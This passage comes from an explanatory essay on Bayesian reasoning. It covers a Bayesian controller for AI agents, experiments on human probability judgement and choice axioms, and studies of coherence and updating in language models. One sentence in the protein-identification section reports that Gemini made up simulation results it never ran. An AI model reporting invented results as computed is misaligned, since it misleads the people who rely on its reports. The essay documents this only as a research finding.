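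Bayes' rule gives little help with thinking of new hypotheses or deciding how much credence to give them. Suppose a doctor divides all her credence between two diseases, then realises that a third could cause the same symptoms. Her credences must add up to 1, so she has to take some from the first two to give to the third. Conditionalization doesn't tell her how much to take, because she hasn't learned that any of her old possibilities is false. She also needs medical knowledge and imagination to think of the third disease.

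AIXI avoids this problem by starting with every computable environment, so it never has to think of a new one, but this works only for an agent with unlimited computation. An agent that can examine only a few hypotheses needs a good way to find them, and giving a hypothesis prior weight doesn't help an agent that hasn't found it. Dominitz and Manski admit, however, that their account is incomplete. Calling a set of possibilities "realistic" or "credible" mostly replaces "intelligent" with another vague word.

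The AI researcher Richard Ngo makes a related objection in *Why I'm not a Bayesian*. Bayesians assign credences to claims that are either true or false, but much of what people know consists of models that are only approximately true. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, is strictly false, so an ideal Bayesian should give it a credence near 0, yet engineers rely on it to send probes to other planets. A Bayesian can instead give high credence to the claim that Newton's theory predicts a probe's path within some margin of error. This works once someone has chosen the model and the margin, but choosing them well is a large part of a scientist's work.

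### A Bayesian controller

Engineers can use Bayesian methods in part of a system without claiming that they account for all of its intelligence. *Position* (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for systems built from several AI agents. Language models, which needn't be Bayesian themselves, would write code, search for information or suggest solutions. A separate controller would decide which model or tool to use, when to stop and when to ask a person. It would hold credences about a few facts that matter to the task and choose the act with the highest expected utility.

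Suppose the controller has to decide whether to release a piece of code. Releasing working code gains 10 units of utility, and releasing broken code loses 40. Testing the code first loses 1 unit but shows for certain whether it works, and the controller can then discard the code if it doesn't.

| Credence that the code works | Release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0 | 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 |
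| 99% | 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 40 = 9.5 | 0.99 × 10 − 1 = 8.9 |

The controller should test the code in the first case and release it in the second. A fixed rule of always testing would waste money when the code is almost certainly good, and a rule of never testing would be reckless when it isn't.

One alternative is to make the language models themselves Bayesian. Papamarkou and colleagues object that maintaining credences over all of a model's internal parameters takes too much computation, and that attempts to train models this way have brought no major breakthroughs. They add that a language model's probabilities are about the next piece of text. These can be spread over several wordings of the same answer, or concentrated on one next word while it remains uncertain whether the code will run. Even with a fully Bayesian model, the system would still have to weigh costs and decide when to stop.

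Another view is that engineers don't need a Bayesian controller, because they can instruct a language model to manage the work. Papamarkou and colleagues accept that this works well for short tasks where mistakes do little harm, and that there is little evidence that the lack of explicit probabilities makes it perform worse. They expect Bayesian control to become more useful as tasks grow longer and mistakes more harmful. This is plausible, but they support it with illustrative designs rather than tests against the simpler method.

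They also consider methods that keep no credences, including worst-case planning and many forms of reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. They concede that decision-making in general doesn't require explicit credences, but they argue for using them because a controller often has to decide whether more information is worth gathering, and credences make that decision straightforward. Even so, someone has to choose which facts the controller tracks. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes today's AI agents as working with tools and environments that nobody has completely modelled in advance. A controller's short list of facts may therefore leave out the one that matters most.

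Papamarkou and colleagues regard unreliable evidence as a key limitation of their proposal. If three language models approve a piece of code because they all learned the same mistake, a controller that treats their approvals as independent will become far too confident, as the diligent doctor did with her two blood tests. They suggest checking the controller's credences against measured results, giving less weight to evidence that may overlap, and passing the decision to a person when the controller's confidence is fragile.

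## Do people reason and choose as the theory says?

Psychologists have to infer what might explain people's behaviour, whereas engineers can give a machine credences and a rule for using them. In experiments, people come close to the Bayesian standard in some perceptual tasks and everyday guesses, but depart from it by a large margin when they handle stated probabilities or choose between gambles.

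### Sight, touch and everyday guesses

Someone who looks at an object while holding it has two estimates of its size, and both contain some error. Suppose her estimates by sight have a typical error of 1 mm, her estimates by touch have one of 2 mm, and the errors are independent. If she averages the two, with a weight of w on sight and 1 − w on touch, her average squared error is:

w² × 1² + (1 − w)² × 2²

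Her typical error is lowest when w, the weight on sight, is 0.8. The general rule is to weight each sense by 1 divided by the square of its typical error. That gives 1 for sight and 1/4 for touch, or 0.8 and 0.2 when scaled to add up to 1. If the object looks 55 mm tall and feels 60 mm tall, she should judge it to be 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 60 = 56 mm tall. Her typical error is then √0.8, or about 0.89 mm, which is smaller than with either sense alone. A Bayesian with no prior opinion about the height would reach the same estimate, as long as the errors follow bell curves.

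Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested this rule in *Humans Integrate Visual and Haptic Information in a Statistically Optimal Fashion* (2002). People judged the height of a ridge by sight, by touch or by both. The equipment could make the ridge look one height and feel another, and Ernst and Banks could add visual noise to make the image less clear. They first measured people's errors with each sense separately. Those measurements fixed the weights that people should use with both senses, so the weights didn't have to be fitted to the combined judgements. People relied mostly on sight when the image was clear and shifted towards touch as it got noisier, by about as much as the rule predicted. Their judgements were also about as precise as the rule implied.

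This is good evidence that perception takes account of how reliable each sense is. It is weaker evidence that the brain represents probabilities, because any process that averaged the two signals with the right weights would produce the same judgements.

In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (2006), Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to make guesses that depend on a prior, such as the age to which a 39-year-old man will live, or a film's total earnings given its earnings so far. The best guess depends on how such quantities vary. Most lifespans are close to the average, so a Bayesian predicts nearly the same lifespan for a man of 18 as for a man of 39. Film earnings vary much more. Suppose the number of films that reach a given total halves each time that total doubles. If we hear a film's earnings at a random point on the way to its total, there is an even chance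 that the total will be more than about 1.4 times that figure. A Bayesian would therefore guess $14 million for a film that has earned $10 million, and $141 million for one that has earned $100 million.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum took their priors from real records. People's median guesses followed the pattern that Bayes' rule predicts from those priors for lifespans, films and most of the other quantities they tested. People overestimated the reigns of Egyptian pharaohs, about which they presumably knew little.

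Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei pointed out in 2008 that a group could produce similar medians even if each member remembered only a couple of examples. Stephan Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Michael Kalish replied in 2009 with an experiment that collected many guesses from each person. The results suggested that individuals know much more than a couple of examples.

### Where people go wrong

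People do much worse when they have to combine a description with a statistic. In 1973 Kahneman and Tversky gave students short personality sketches of people drawn from a group of 100. They told some students that the group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others that it contained 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a sketch describes an engineer should be about 5.4 times as high with 70 engineers as with 30. A sketch that has a 50% chance of describing an engineer when there are 30 should have about an 84% chance when there are 70. The two sets of students gave almost the same answers, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect. They used the proportions correctly when they had no sketch to read.

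Medical training doesn't prevent people from ignoring base rates. In 1978 Ward Casscells and colleagues asked 60 students and staff at Harvard Medical School for the chance that someone who tests positive for a disease has it. The disease affects one person in 1,000, and the test has a 5% false-positive rate. If the test never misses a case, the chance is about 2%. Only 11 people gave that answer, and 27 said 95%.

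The wording of the problem makes a large difference. In 1995 Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found that people reasoned in a Bayesian way on 16% of such problems when the information came as percentages, and on 46% when it came as counts, such as "10 out of every 1,000 women". Counts make the arithmetic easier, as they did for the doctor who pictured 10,000 patients, so arithmetic is part of the difficulty. But even with counts, more than half of the answers were wrong.

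People also sometimes give new evidence too little weight. In experiments from the 1960s, people saw chips drawn from a bag that was equally likely to contain 70% or 30% red chips. After eight red chips and four blue ones, the chance that the bag was mostly red was about 97%, but people typically said 70% to 80%. Because people underuse the evidence in this kind of problem but neglect the prior in another, no single correction to Bayes' rule describes both mistakes.

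Perception has failures too, which Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison reviewed in *Suboptimality in Perceptual Decision Making* (2018). For example, if one of two faint signals is three times as common as the other, an observer who can't tell which she saw should usually report the common one. People do favor the common one, but typically not enough. Rahnev and Denison also found that people's confidence often doesn't match their accuracy, and that people sometimes give the wrong weights to information from different senses when combining it. They proposed that researchers stop asking whether perception is optimal and build models that explain both its successes and its errors.

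Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, is the main alternative to expected utility as a description of how people choose between gambles. It treats outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, gives losses more weight than gains, and replaces probabilities with decision weights. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates for gains, a 5% chance gets a weight of about 13% and a 95% chance gets about 79%. This explains why the same person may buy a lottery ticket and also pay heavily to turn a near-certain gain into a certain one.

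Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2021) compared such theories on a much larger scale in *Using Large-Scale Experiments and Machine Learning to Discover Theories of Human Decision-Making*. They collected people's choices between two gambles in roughly 10,000 problems. They then trained neural networks to predict the choices, with each network limited to the form of a particular theory. A network that could learn any utility function predicted better than one that used only each gamble's average payoff. A network that could also distort the probabilities, as in prospect theory, predicted better still.

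The best models let people's treatment of a gamble depend on what the other gamble offers, which neither theory allows. One fairly simple model of this kind did almost as well as a network with no restrictions. It mixed two utility functions and two ways of weighting probabilities, in proportions that changed from problem to problem. Expected utility theory can't reproduce this, because it gives each gamble a value that doesn't depend on the alternatives. However, the models predicted the proportion of people who chose each gamble, so some of this complexity may come from differences between people.

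### Can a Bayesian model fit anything?

When people depart from Bayes' rule, a modeller can often restore the fit by changing the prior or goal that the model assumes. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued in 2012 that psychology was full of Bayesian "just-so stories", which could make almost any behaviour look optimal. In *The Bayesian boom*, Hahn (2014) summarises their complaint that researchers can freely choose the priors, likelihoods and utilities, and that the resulting models rarely predict better than simpler alternatives.

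The psychologist Peter Wason published a puzzle in 1966 that is a good test of this complaint. Four cards show E, K, 2 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they would turn over to find out whether this rule is true: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Only E and 7 can prove the rule false. Almost everyone picks E, but most people also pick 2 and only a few pick 7. Wason concluded that people look for cases that fit a rule and neglect those that could refute it.

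In 1994 Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater gave a Bayesian explanation. Suppose people treat the four cards as a sample from a large deck and want to learn as much as possible about whether the rule holds throughout it. In a simple version of their model, a woman gives equal credence to the rule and to there being no connection between letters and numbers. Her uncertainty is then 1 bit, and the table shows how much of it she can expect each card to remove in two different decks:

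| Card | 22% vowels, 27% even numbers | 50% vowels, 60% even numbers |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| K | 0.06 | 0.12 |

In the first deck, ranking the cards by usefulness gives the same order as people's preferences. In the second, 7 is the most useful card and 2 the least. So the model's ranking can match people's usual choices or nearly reverse them, depending on how common vowels and even numbers are.

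Crupi and Calzavarini (2023), in *Critique of pure Bayesian cognitive science*, object that the data led the modellers to assume that vowels and even numbers are rare. A theory gets little support from fitting results that researchers used to set its parameters, and much more from predicting other results. They accept the method as a way of inventing models, in which a researcher specifies a goal and an environment, works out the best behaviour, and revises the assumptions if people behave differently. But the fact that people ought to reason in a certain way is not evidence that they do, so Crupi and Calzavarini criticise researchers who prefer a Bayesian model to a rival that fits equally well because the Bayesian model portrays people as rational.

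This is mostly right, although success in an environment can be evidence of how a creature works if learning or evolution has had time to shape it. The networks that learned to forecast coin tosses became nearly Bayesian because training penalised their errors. A psychologist can argue similarly about vision, where people get constant practice and feedback. The argument is much less convincing for puzzles about cards, and a Dutch book argument would not strengthen it in either case.

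Hahn replies that critics confuse flexible theories with vague ones. A model with an adjustable number makes exact predictions once we fix that number, so researchers can test it across all the possible settings. Her example is a model of how people sort objects into groups, which the psychologist John Anderson published in 1991. When someone has already sorted n objects, the model's prior probability that the next one belongs to a new group is:

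P(new group) = (1 − c) / ((1 − c) + c × n)

This probability depends heavily on c. After four objects, it is 20% if c is 0.5 and about 69% if c is 0.1. But when researchers compared the model's predictions with people's behaviour over a range of settings, some rival models did better, so the model doesn't fit everything.

Other Bayesian models have no adjustable numbers. In a study by Adam Harris and Hahn, people used the reports of several unreliable witnesses to judge where a body was likely to be, and the task supplied the prior. The experiments with bags of chips also left no numbers to adjust, which is why they could show that people's answers were wrong.

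Hahn's reply shows that Bayesian models are not inherently unfalsifiable, but Crupi and Calzavarini's objection still applies when researchers choose the prior after seeing the data. Since every undominated rule is best for some prior, finding a prior that fits someone's behaviour may show only that the behaviour isn't dominated. Ernst and Banks avoided this problem by measuring people's errors beforehand, and Griffiths and Tenenbaum largely avoided it by using real records. For Wason's cards, the best test is to change how common the letters and numbers are and see whether people's choices change. Such experiments have had mixed results.

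### Would people correct themselves?

When people depart from expected utility theory, they may be making mistakes that they would correct if someone pointed them out. Savage made Allais's choices at first, then decided that they conflicted with the sure-thing principle and changed one of them. He wrote that he had "corrected an error".

In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether arguments would persuade people to obey the sure-thing principle. They asked 29 students to choose in Allais's and Ellsberg's problems, then showed them arguments for and against the principle. Few students changed their choices to obey it. The sample was small and the choices were hypothetical, but Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse have since repeated the study with more people and real money. According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg,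 Hippel and colleagues, 2024), they confirmed one of the original study's odder findings, that people violated the principle systematically only after reading the arguments.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, got a result more favourable to the theory by first asking people about the axioms. They presented each axiom to 110 subjects, mostly students, as a rule about coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. The transitivity rule, for example, would select A over C for anyone who had chosen A over B and B over C. Subjects could let the rule make a choice for them or make it themselves, and either choice could determine their pay. They took the rule about 85% of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck also included a reversed version of each rule, such as one that would select C over A, to check that subjects weren't just agreeing to everything. Subjects took these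 reversed rules only about 10% of the time.

The subjects then chose between actual lotteries, and wanting to obey an axiom didn't help them obey it. Those who had taken a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had declined it, a difference that is not statistically significant.

In the last stage, subjects saw each rule they had adopted beside the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. The table gives the results for four of the six rules and for each set as a whole. Irrelevant alternatives is the rule that removing an option someone didn't choose should not change what she chooses. Dominance is the rule that she should choose one lottery over another if, for any given prize, it gives her at least as good a chance of getting something better.

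| Rule broken | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Stayed inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six rules | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All six reversed rules | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In the remaining cases, subjects made some other change. Nielsen and Rehbeck regard the 47% as mistakes by the subjects' own standards. They suggest tiredness explains some of the 37%, because subjects left more conflicts unresolved towards the end.

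The overall figure combines very different axioms, of which independence matters most to the dispute about expected utility. Nielsen and Rehbeck studied independence separately with 500 people online. When people broke the independence rule, they changed their choices to fit it in 31% of cases, the same rate as for the reversed rule, which nobody should want to follow.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data one axiom at a time. They also weighted people and axioms more equally, because someone who broke many rules had counted many times in the original figures. They found that subjects revised more for the true rule than for its reverse in only two cases, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. For some other axioms, there are too few data to conclude much. For example, only 5% of subjects had adopted the reverse of the rule that a person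 should make the same choice when asked again, leaving almost nothing to compare. The result for independence is more secure because the online sample was large.

Bayle and colleagues then ran a new experiment with 451 people, but only on irrelevant alternatives. They found the same pattern as before, with smaller effects. 78% of people took the rule, and those who broke it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the reversed rule. However, 51% took the reversed rule. Since the two groups add up to 129%, at least 29% of people must have taken both rules, which contradict each other. Taking a rule in this kind of experiment therefore doesn't show that someone has thought about it and agreed.

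Bayle and colleagues give two explanations for the result on independence. One is that people reject the axiom, as the persistence of Allais's choices suggests. The other is that rules about mixtures of lotteries are hard to understand, so people don't recognise that they have broken them. The violations count against independence as a norm only if people understand the axiom.

### Smaller steps and clearer pictures

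If complexity is the obstacle, people should accept independence more readily when it is split into simpler parts. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, divided it into six axioms. One of these requires someone to make the same choice whether she sees a lottery in two stages or only the overall chances. They asked 596 students at Cornell University to make hypothetical investments for retirement, then showed them pairs of their choices that conflicted. The students could say that it made sense to choose differently, or change one or both choices.

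Among the 237 who took part again a few weeks later, the rate of inconsistent choices across the six axioms fell from 22.4% at the start to 8.4% at the end, and the rate of circular preferences fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. These large drops suggest that many people accept most of what independence requires once they can see it.

The students may also have taken the question as a hint that they had made a mistake. Benjamin and colleagues tried to check this by showing them pairs of choices that were already consistent. The students revised only 1.9% of these, compared with 46% of the inconsistent pairs. This rules out changes made at random, but the students could still have taken the question as a hint, since two different answers side by side look more like an error than two matching ones. Better evidence against this explanation is that violations of one of the six axioms didn't become less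 common at all. Under that axiom, a person's choice shouldn't depend on what might have happened but didn't. Students who were only trying to please the experimenters would probably have revised their choices to follow it too.

The latest version of Herweg and colleagues' paper, by Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), comes to nearly the opposite conclusion from Nielsen and Rehbeck. They suspected that the absurd reversed rules had made the real axioms look better, so they left them out. They also displayed the lotteries in a way that gave people a reason to break the axioms. In this example, the computer draws one of four states:

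| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of paying €30, but the first has a 62% chance of paying at least €9 and the second only 58%, so the first is better by the dominance rule. Someone who hates regret could still prefer the second, because in the last column the first pays nothing and the second pays €30.

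After choosing, the 237 subjects reviewed all their decisions about each axiom together. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the subject ended up endorsing the axiom and obeying it, and intentional if she ended up declining the axiom and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations that fitted either description were intentional. Of the subjects, about 11% never broke an axiom, 11% broke them only by mistake and 23% broke them only intentionally. The behavior of the other 54% or so was harder to interpret.

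Much of the disagreement with Nielsen and Rehbeck comes from whom each team counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck counted only people who had accepted an axiom before breaking it, which leaves out anyone who disliked the axiom from the start. Herweg and colleagues included these people. When Herweg and colleagues excluded them, the share of violations that were intentional fell from 73% to 43% for transitivity, and from 91% to 63% for branch independence, an axiom closely related to the sure-thing principle.

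But their definition favours counting violations as intentional. Someone who declines an axiom, breaks it and then clicks through the last stage without changing anything counts as breaking it intentionally. She can count as making a mistake only if she corrects it. In about 71% of the cases counted as intentional, the subject's view of the axiom was the same at the end as at the beginning. Some of these people had surely thought about it and meant what they did, but others may have just wanted to finish.

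The display also affected how often subjects broke the dominance rule. When Herweg and colleagues listed each lottery's prizes in order of size instead, none of another 112 subjects broke it, though 52% of the main group had done so at least once. So people seem to accept dominance when they can easily see which lottery is better. But subjects broke branch independence slightly more often with the plainer display, and about 86% of the clear cases were still intentional.

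### What agreement can show about a norm

A person's approval of an axiom in the abstract is weak evidence, because she may not foresee what it requires. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory, 83% of subjects adopted the independence rule, and three-quarters of those then broke it. Someone might similarly approve of the rule "always keep your promises" until she has to break one to take an injured child to hospital. Her opinion is more informative when she considers the rule and the case together. Even then, she can reasonably keep the rule as a general guide and make an exception. Some of the subjects who stayed inconsistent may have been doing this.

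People sometimes revise a choice without considering it more carefully. Nielsen and Rehbeck's online subjects took a short test that measures whether people stop to check an answer that feels right. Those with below-average scores were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit the independence axiom (36%) as to drop the axiom (17%). Those with above-average scores were about equally likely to change their choices (27%) or drop the axiom (30%). This is only a correlation, but it is some evidence against the view that careful thought leads people to the axiom.

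People who got Casscells and colleagues' disease-test problem wrong would have to accept a correction once they counted the patients, because the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. There is no similar check for the independence axiom, so a defender has to find some other fault in the choice of someone who understands the axiom and still breaks it.

This evidence counts most against defenders who rely on representation theorems, because they claim that the axioms are too plausible for a reasonable person to reject. It counts less against Gustafsson's money-pump arguments, because people could be open to exploitation even if they are happy with their choices.

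The experiments support some axioms much better than others. People tend to correct circular preferences when they notice them and to avoid dominated lotteries when the dominance is visible, but many keep violating independence. Buchak's theory also rules out circular preferences and dominated choices while permitting some violations of independence, so the evidence fits her norm at least as well as it fits expected utility. The experiments did not test completeness. Benjamin and colleagues assumed it, and subjects in the other two laboratories had to pick a lottery every time, even if they had no preference.

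## Do AI language models have coherent beliefs and preferences?

Researchers can put similar questions to AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model normally carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so researchers can ask it thousands of related questions separately and check whether the answers are consistent. A person who has just put the chance of rain at 60% will remember that answer when asked about the chance of no rain.

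Developers train language models to predict, much as researchers trained the small networks that became nearly Bayesian at forecasting coin tosses. But language models predict text, so a model could be very good at predicting the next word and still write down probabilities that contradict each other.

### A bookmaker's profit

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used the Dutch book to measure incoherence. They showed each model a stock's daily returns for the previous 60 days and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in a certain range. They repeated the question for 14 overlapping ranges, each in a fresh conversation. Then they calculated the largest profit per dollar staked that a bookmaker could guarantee by betting against the answers.

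In one of their examples, three of a model's answers don't fit together. Each ticket pays $1 if the return falls in its range:

| Next day's return | Model's probability | Bookmaker's bet |
|---|---|---|
| Down by up to one standard deviation | 0.4000 | Buys a third of a ticket |
| Unchanged, or up by less than one | 0.3833 | Buys a third of a ticket |
| Either of these | 0.8167 | Sells a third of a ticket |

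The third range is the first two combined, so its probability should be their sum, 0.7833. The bookmaker pays (0.4000 + 0.3833)/3 = $0.2611 and receives 0.8167/3 = $0.2722. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so he keeps about $0.011.

By de Finetti's theorem, this profit is zero exactly when the answers fit some probability distribution. The profit also measures how far the answers are from coherence. The smallest adjustment that would make these answers consistent is to raise the first two by 0.011 and lower the third by 0.011. On this scale, the gardener with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain scores 0.05.

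Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models: three versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Sol and Terra), five Claude models (Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5), GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Small 3.2. The average profit ranged from about 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. A gardener with Mistral's score might have a credence of 0.7 in rain and 0.7 in no rain, while one with GPT-OSS-120B's score might have 0.502 in each.

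Rounding could add at most 0.00005, too little to explain even GPT-OSS-120B's small score. Chance isn't the main cause either, since 95% of its answers stayed the same when the questions were repeated. Its answers were less coherent when the questions also covered a second stock or later days, because the answers could then conflict in more ways.

Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect, though Andrews and Sarkar tried them only on GPT-OSS-120B. Its answers became less coherent when the person asking mentioned that she had drunk coffee that morning or that her phone battery was at 70%. The worst remarks, which increased the profit roughly tenfold, were that she felt optimistic and that her gut told her the probability was around 70%. If a remark like this pulls every answer towards 70%, as random numbers pull people's estimates, it will raise the model's probabilities for some events and also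 for their opposites. A relevant news headline about the company also greatly increased incoherence, although news should change a forecaster's probabilities without making them contradict each other.

### Are coherent models more accurate?

The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. This seems to support the accuracy argument for probabilism, but the models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. Their average squared error per forecast ranged from 0.197 to 0.216.

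The argument guarantees that some coherent forecasts would be more accurate than a model's incoherent ones, but the guaranteed improvement can be tiny. Correcting the three forecasts in the example would reduce their average squared error by about 0.0001, which is less than 1% of the gap between the most and least accurate models. With forecasts of 0.7 for an event and 0.7 for its opposite, the guaranteed improvement would be 0.04, about twice that gap. So large inconsistencies must make a model less accurate, but small ones can't explain much of the difference in accuracy between two good models. More likely, whatever makes a model good at forecasting also makes its answers more consistent.

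Memorization may also have inflated the correlation. The stock prices came from August to December 2025, and some of the models may have been trained on later data. A model that had memorized the prices would be accurate and perfectly coherent. Andrews and Sarkar withheld the companies' names in this test, which makes recall harder but not impossible.

The correlation doesn't show that making a model more coherent would make it more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. They suggest using the bookmaker's profit to reward models for coherence during training. If developers rewarded nothing else, a model could earn the maximum reward by giving the same range a probability of 1 every day. The measure is more useful as a warning, because it can be calculated before anyone knows the outcome, even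 for forecasts ten years ahead, and a large profit shows that at least some of the forecasts need to change.

### One model, many conversations

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen2.5 32B about future events. These are some of Gemini's answers when each question had its own conversation:

| Questions | Answers | Problem |
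|---|---|---|
| Will China blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026? Will it not? | 35%, 88% | They add up to 123% |
| Will Nvidia's shares close below $150 on any day in 2026? Below $140? | 80%, 90% | The second can't happen without the first |
| Will a conflict between India and Pakistan kill at least 1,000 people before 2027? Will the death toll reach four figures? | 3%, 10% | The questions mean the same |

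When each question was asked in a separate conversation, more than half of the question sets produced a contradiction for almost every model and type of problem. The rate fell to 10% for Gemini and one set in 30 for Gemma when the questions came one after another in the same conversation.

The first figure is probably somewhat too high because Filbry and colleagues counted any difference, however small, and some of their questions don't match exactly. For example, they treated Elon Musk being removed as head of Tesla and still holding the job as opposites, but he could also resign. Neither problem explains the inconsistent answers in the table.

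Whether a language model's conflicting answers show incoherence depends on what we count as the agent. Two doctors who give a patient different odds aren't incoherent, because the laws of probability allow different people to disagree. Gemini's answers of 35% and 88% are the same kind of disagreement if each conversation is a separate agent, but they are a contradiction if the agent is the model that produced both.

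If a company uses Gemini to trade tickets with thousands of customers at once, one customer could sell it a ticket on a blockade for $0.35 in one conversation and a ticket on no blockade for $0.88 in another. The company would have paid $1.23 for two tickets that together return $1, so it has good reason to treat Gemini as one agent across all its conversations. Someone who asks a single question isn't exposed to this loss and just needs an accurate answer.

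Coherence within a conversation can also be shallow. Once a model has answered 35%, it can subtract that from 100% to answer the opposite question. If the opposite question had come first, it might have answered 88%, and then 12% to the original question. Both conversations would be coherent, but we couldn't tell from them whether 35% or 12%, if either, was the model's credence in the original claim. The same problem affects one of Andrews and Sarkar's more encouraging results, that GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent when it answered all 14 questions at once.

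Filbry and colleagues propose that AI systems for scientific research keep an explicit record of their credences and carry it from one conversation to the next. The agent would then be the model and its record together, and people could inspect the record.

### Updating on evidence

To test how models update their beliefs, Filbry and colleagues invented a science, so that no model could have memorised the answers. The models had to identify a protein from measurements, given a prior and a description of how the measurements varied for each protein. In a small example with four equally likely proteins, one measurement is about 29 times as likely if the protein is "Xylocorein" as if it is "Nebulase", and it practically rules out the other two. By Bayes' rule, the credence in Xylocorein should be 29/30, or about 97%. Gemma 4 31B gave 64% when it had to answer immediately and 97% when it could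 write out its reasoning first.

The full test gave Qwen2.5 32B, Phi-4, two versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 35B eight proteins and let them choose up to six experiments. Without reasoning, all five models did badly. On average, their final credence in the right protein was more than 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian who also chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the two Gemma models and Qwen3.6 came close to the exact answers. Their remaining mistakes came from arithmetic slips or running out of space to finish. They also used a lot of computation rechecking answers that were already right.

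In a harder version, no formula gives the answer, so the sensible method is to simulate many random cases. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's credences in one such problem:

| Protein | Correct | Reasoning and code | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 37% | 10% | 55% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 21% | 1% | 45% |
| Luminase | 16% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
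| Somatoplexin | 26% | 27% | 85% | 0% |

When Gemini could only reason, without running code, it recognised that it needed a simulation and made up the results. When Filbry and colleagues told it not to simulate, it ruled out two proteins that were still quite likely, an especially serious error because Bayes' rule can never raise a credence of zero. When Gemini could run code, it wrote a correct simulation and came close to the right answer. Filbry and colleagues didn't test other models with code.

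These results show that recent models can apply Bayes' rule when given the prior and the likelihoods and asked for the posterior, but not that they have beliefs that change in this way. A medical student can solve such a problem in an exam and still neglect base rates when diagnosing patients. The model also relied on its tools to get the code result, and people, too, do better at probability with pen and paper.

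A second test is more relevant to whether models update their own beliefs. The models played twenty questions to identify an animal. Filbry and colleagues asked each model for its own likelihoods, meaning how likely each animal was to fit each answer, and used Bayes' rule to calculate what its credences should then be. When Gemma 4 31B used reasoning, its actual credences stayed mostly consistent with the calculated ones for up to ten questions. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chacha Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar check, which compared models' updated credences with those implied by their own priors and likelihoods.

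Some researchers have tried to correct models' poor updating. Linlu Qiu and colleagues (2026) give models further training to update in a more Bayesian way, a method they call Bayesian teaching. Another approach, BED-LLM, asks the model only simple questions, such as whether a particular animal swims, and has a separate program calculate the credences. Filbry and colleagues found that three recent reasoning models guessed animals about as well without the separate program, so a model that can do the calculation itself may not need one for short games.

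### Drift over time

An ideal Bayesian's credences don't drift in a predictable direction. If the gardener expected her credence in rain to rise on average, she should already have raised it. In 2024, Fabian Falck and colleagues found that language models broke this rule in artificial tasks such as generating random numbers, and concluded the models weren't Bayesian in general. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary multiple-choice questions, having it answer the same question many times in a row with its earlier answers in view. Its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers, then settled down. The early shift breaks the rule, because a model's own repeated answers shouldn't systematically change its view. But the later stability doesn't prove the model had become Bayesian, since individual credences can still move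 wrongly while the average stays the same.

New evidence can cause a different kind of drift. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B play games in which they had to infer something hidden, such as their opponent's type. If one type plays action A 80% of the time and another 40%, seeing A should double the odds that the opponent is the first type.

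Sobotka and colleagues also looked for beliefs inside the models. They trained simple formulas, called probes, to predict the hidden fact from each network's internal activity. These beliefs were more accurate than the ones the models stated when asked in four of five comparisons, and at first they changed much as Bayes' rule requires. But the correlation between the actual and correct changes fell to less than half its initial value by the tenth round of the simplest game, and by the third turn of two more complicated ones. In the simplest game, Llama's early updates were about the right size, but later ones were too small.

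The probes measured each network before it had written anything, so the drift may be another weakness of answering without reasoning. Still, the drift shows that a model can pass a short test of updating and fail a longer one.

### Are the numbers beliefs?

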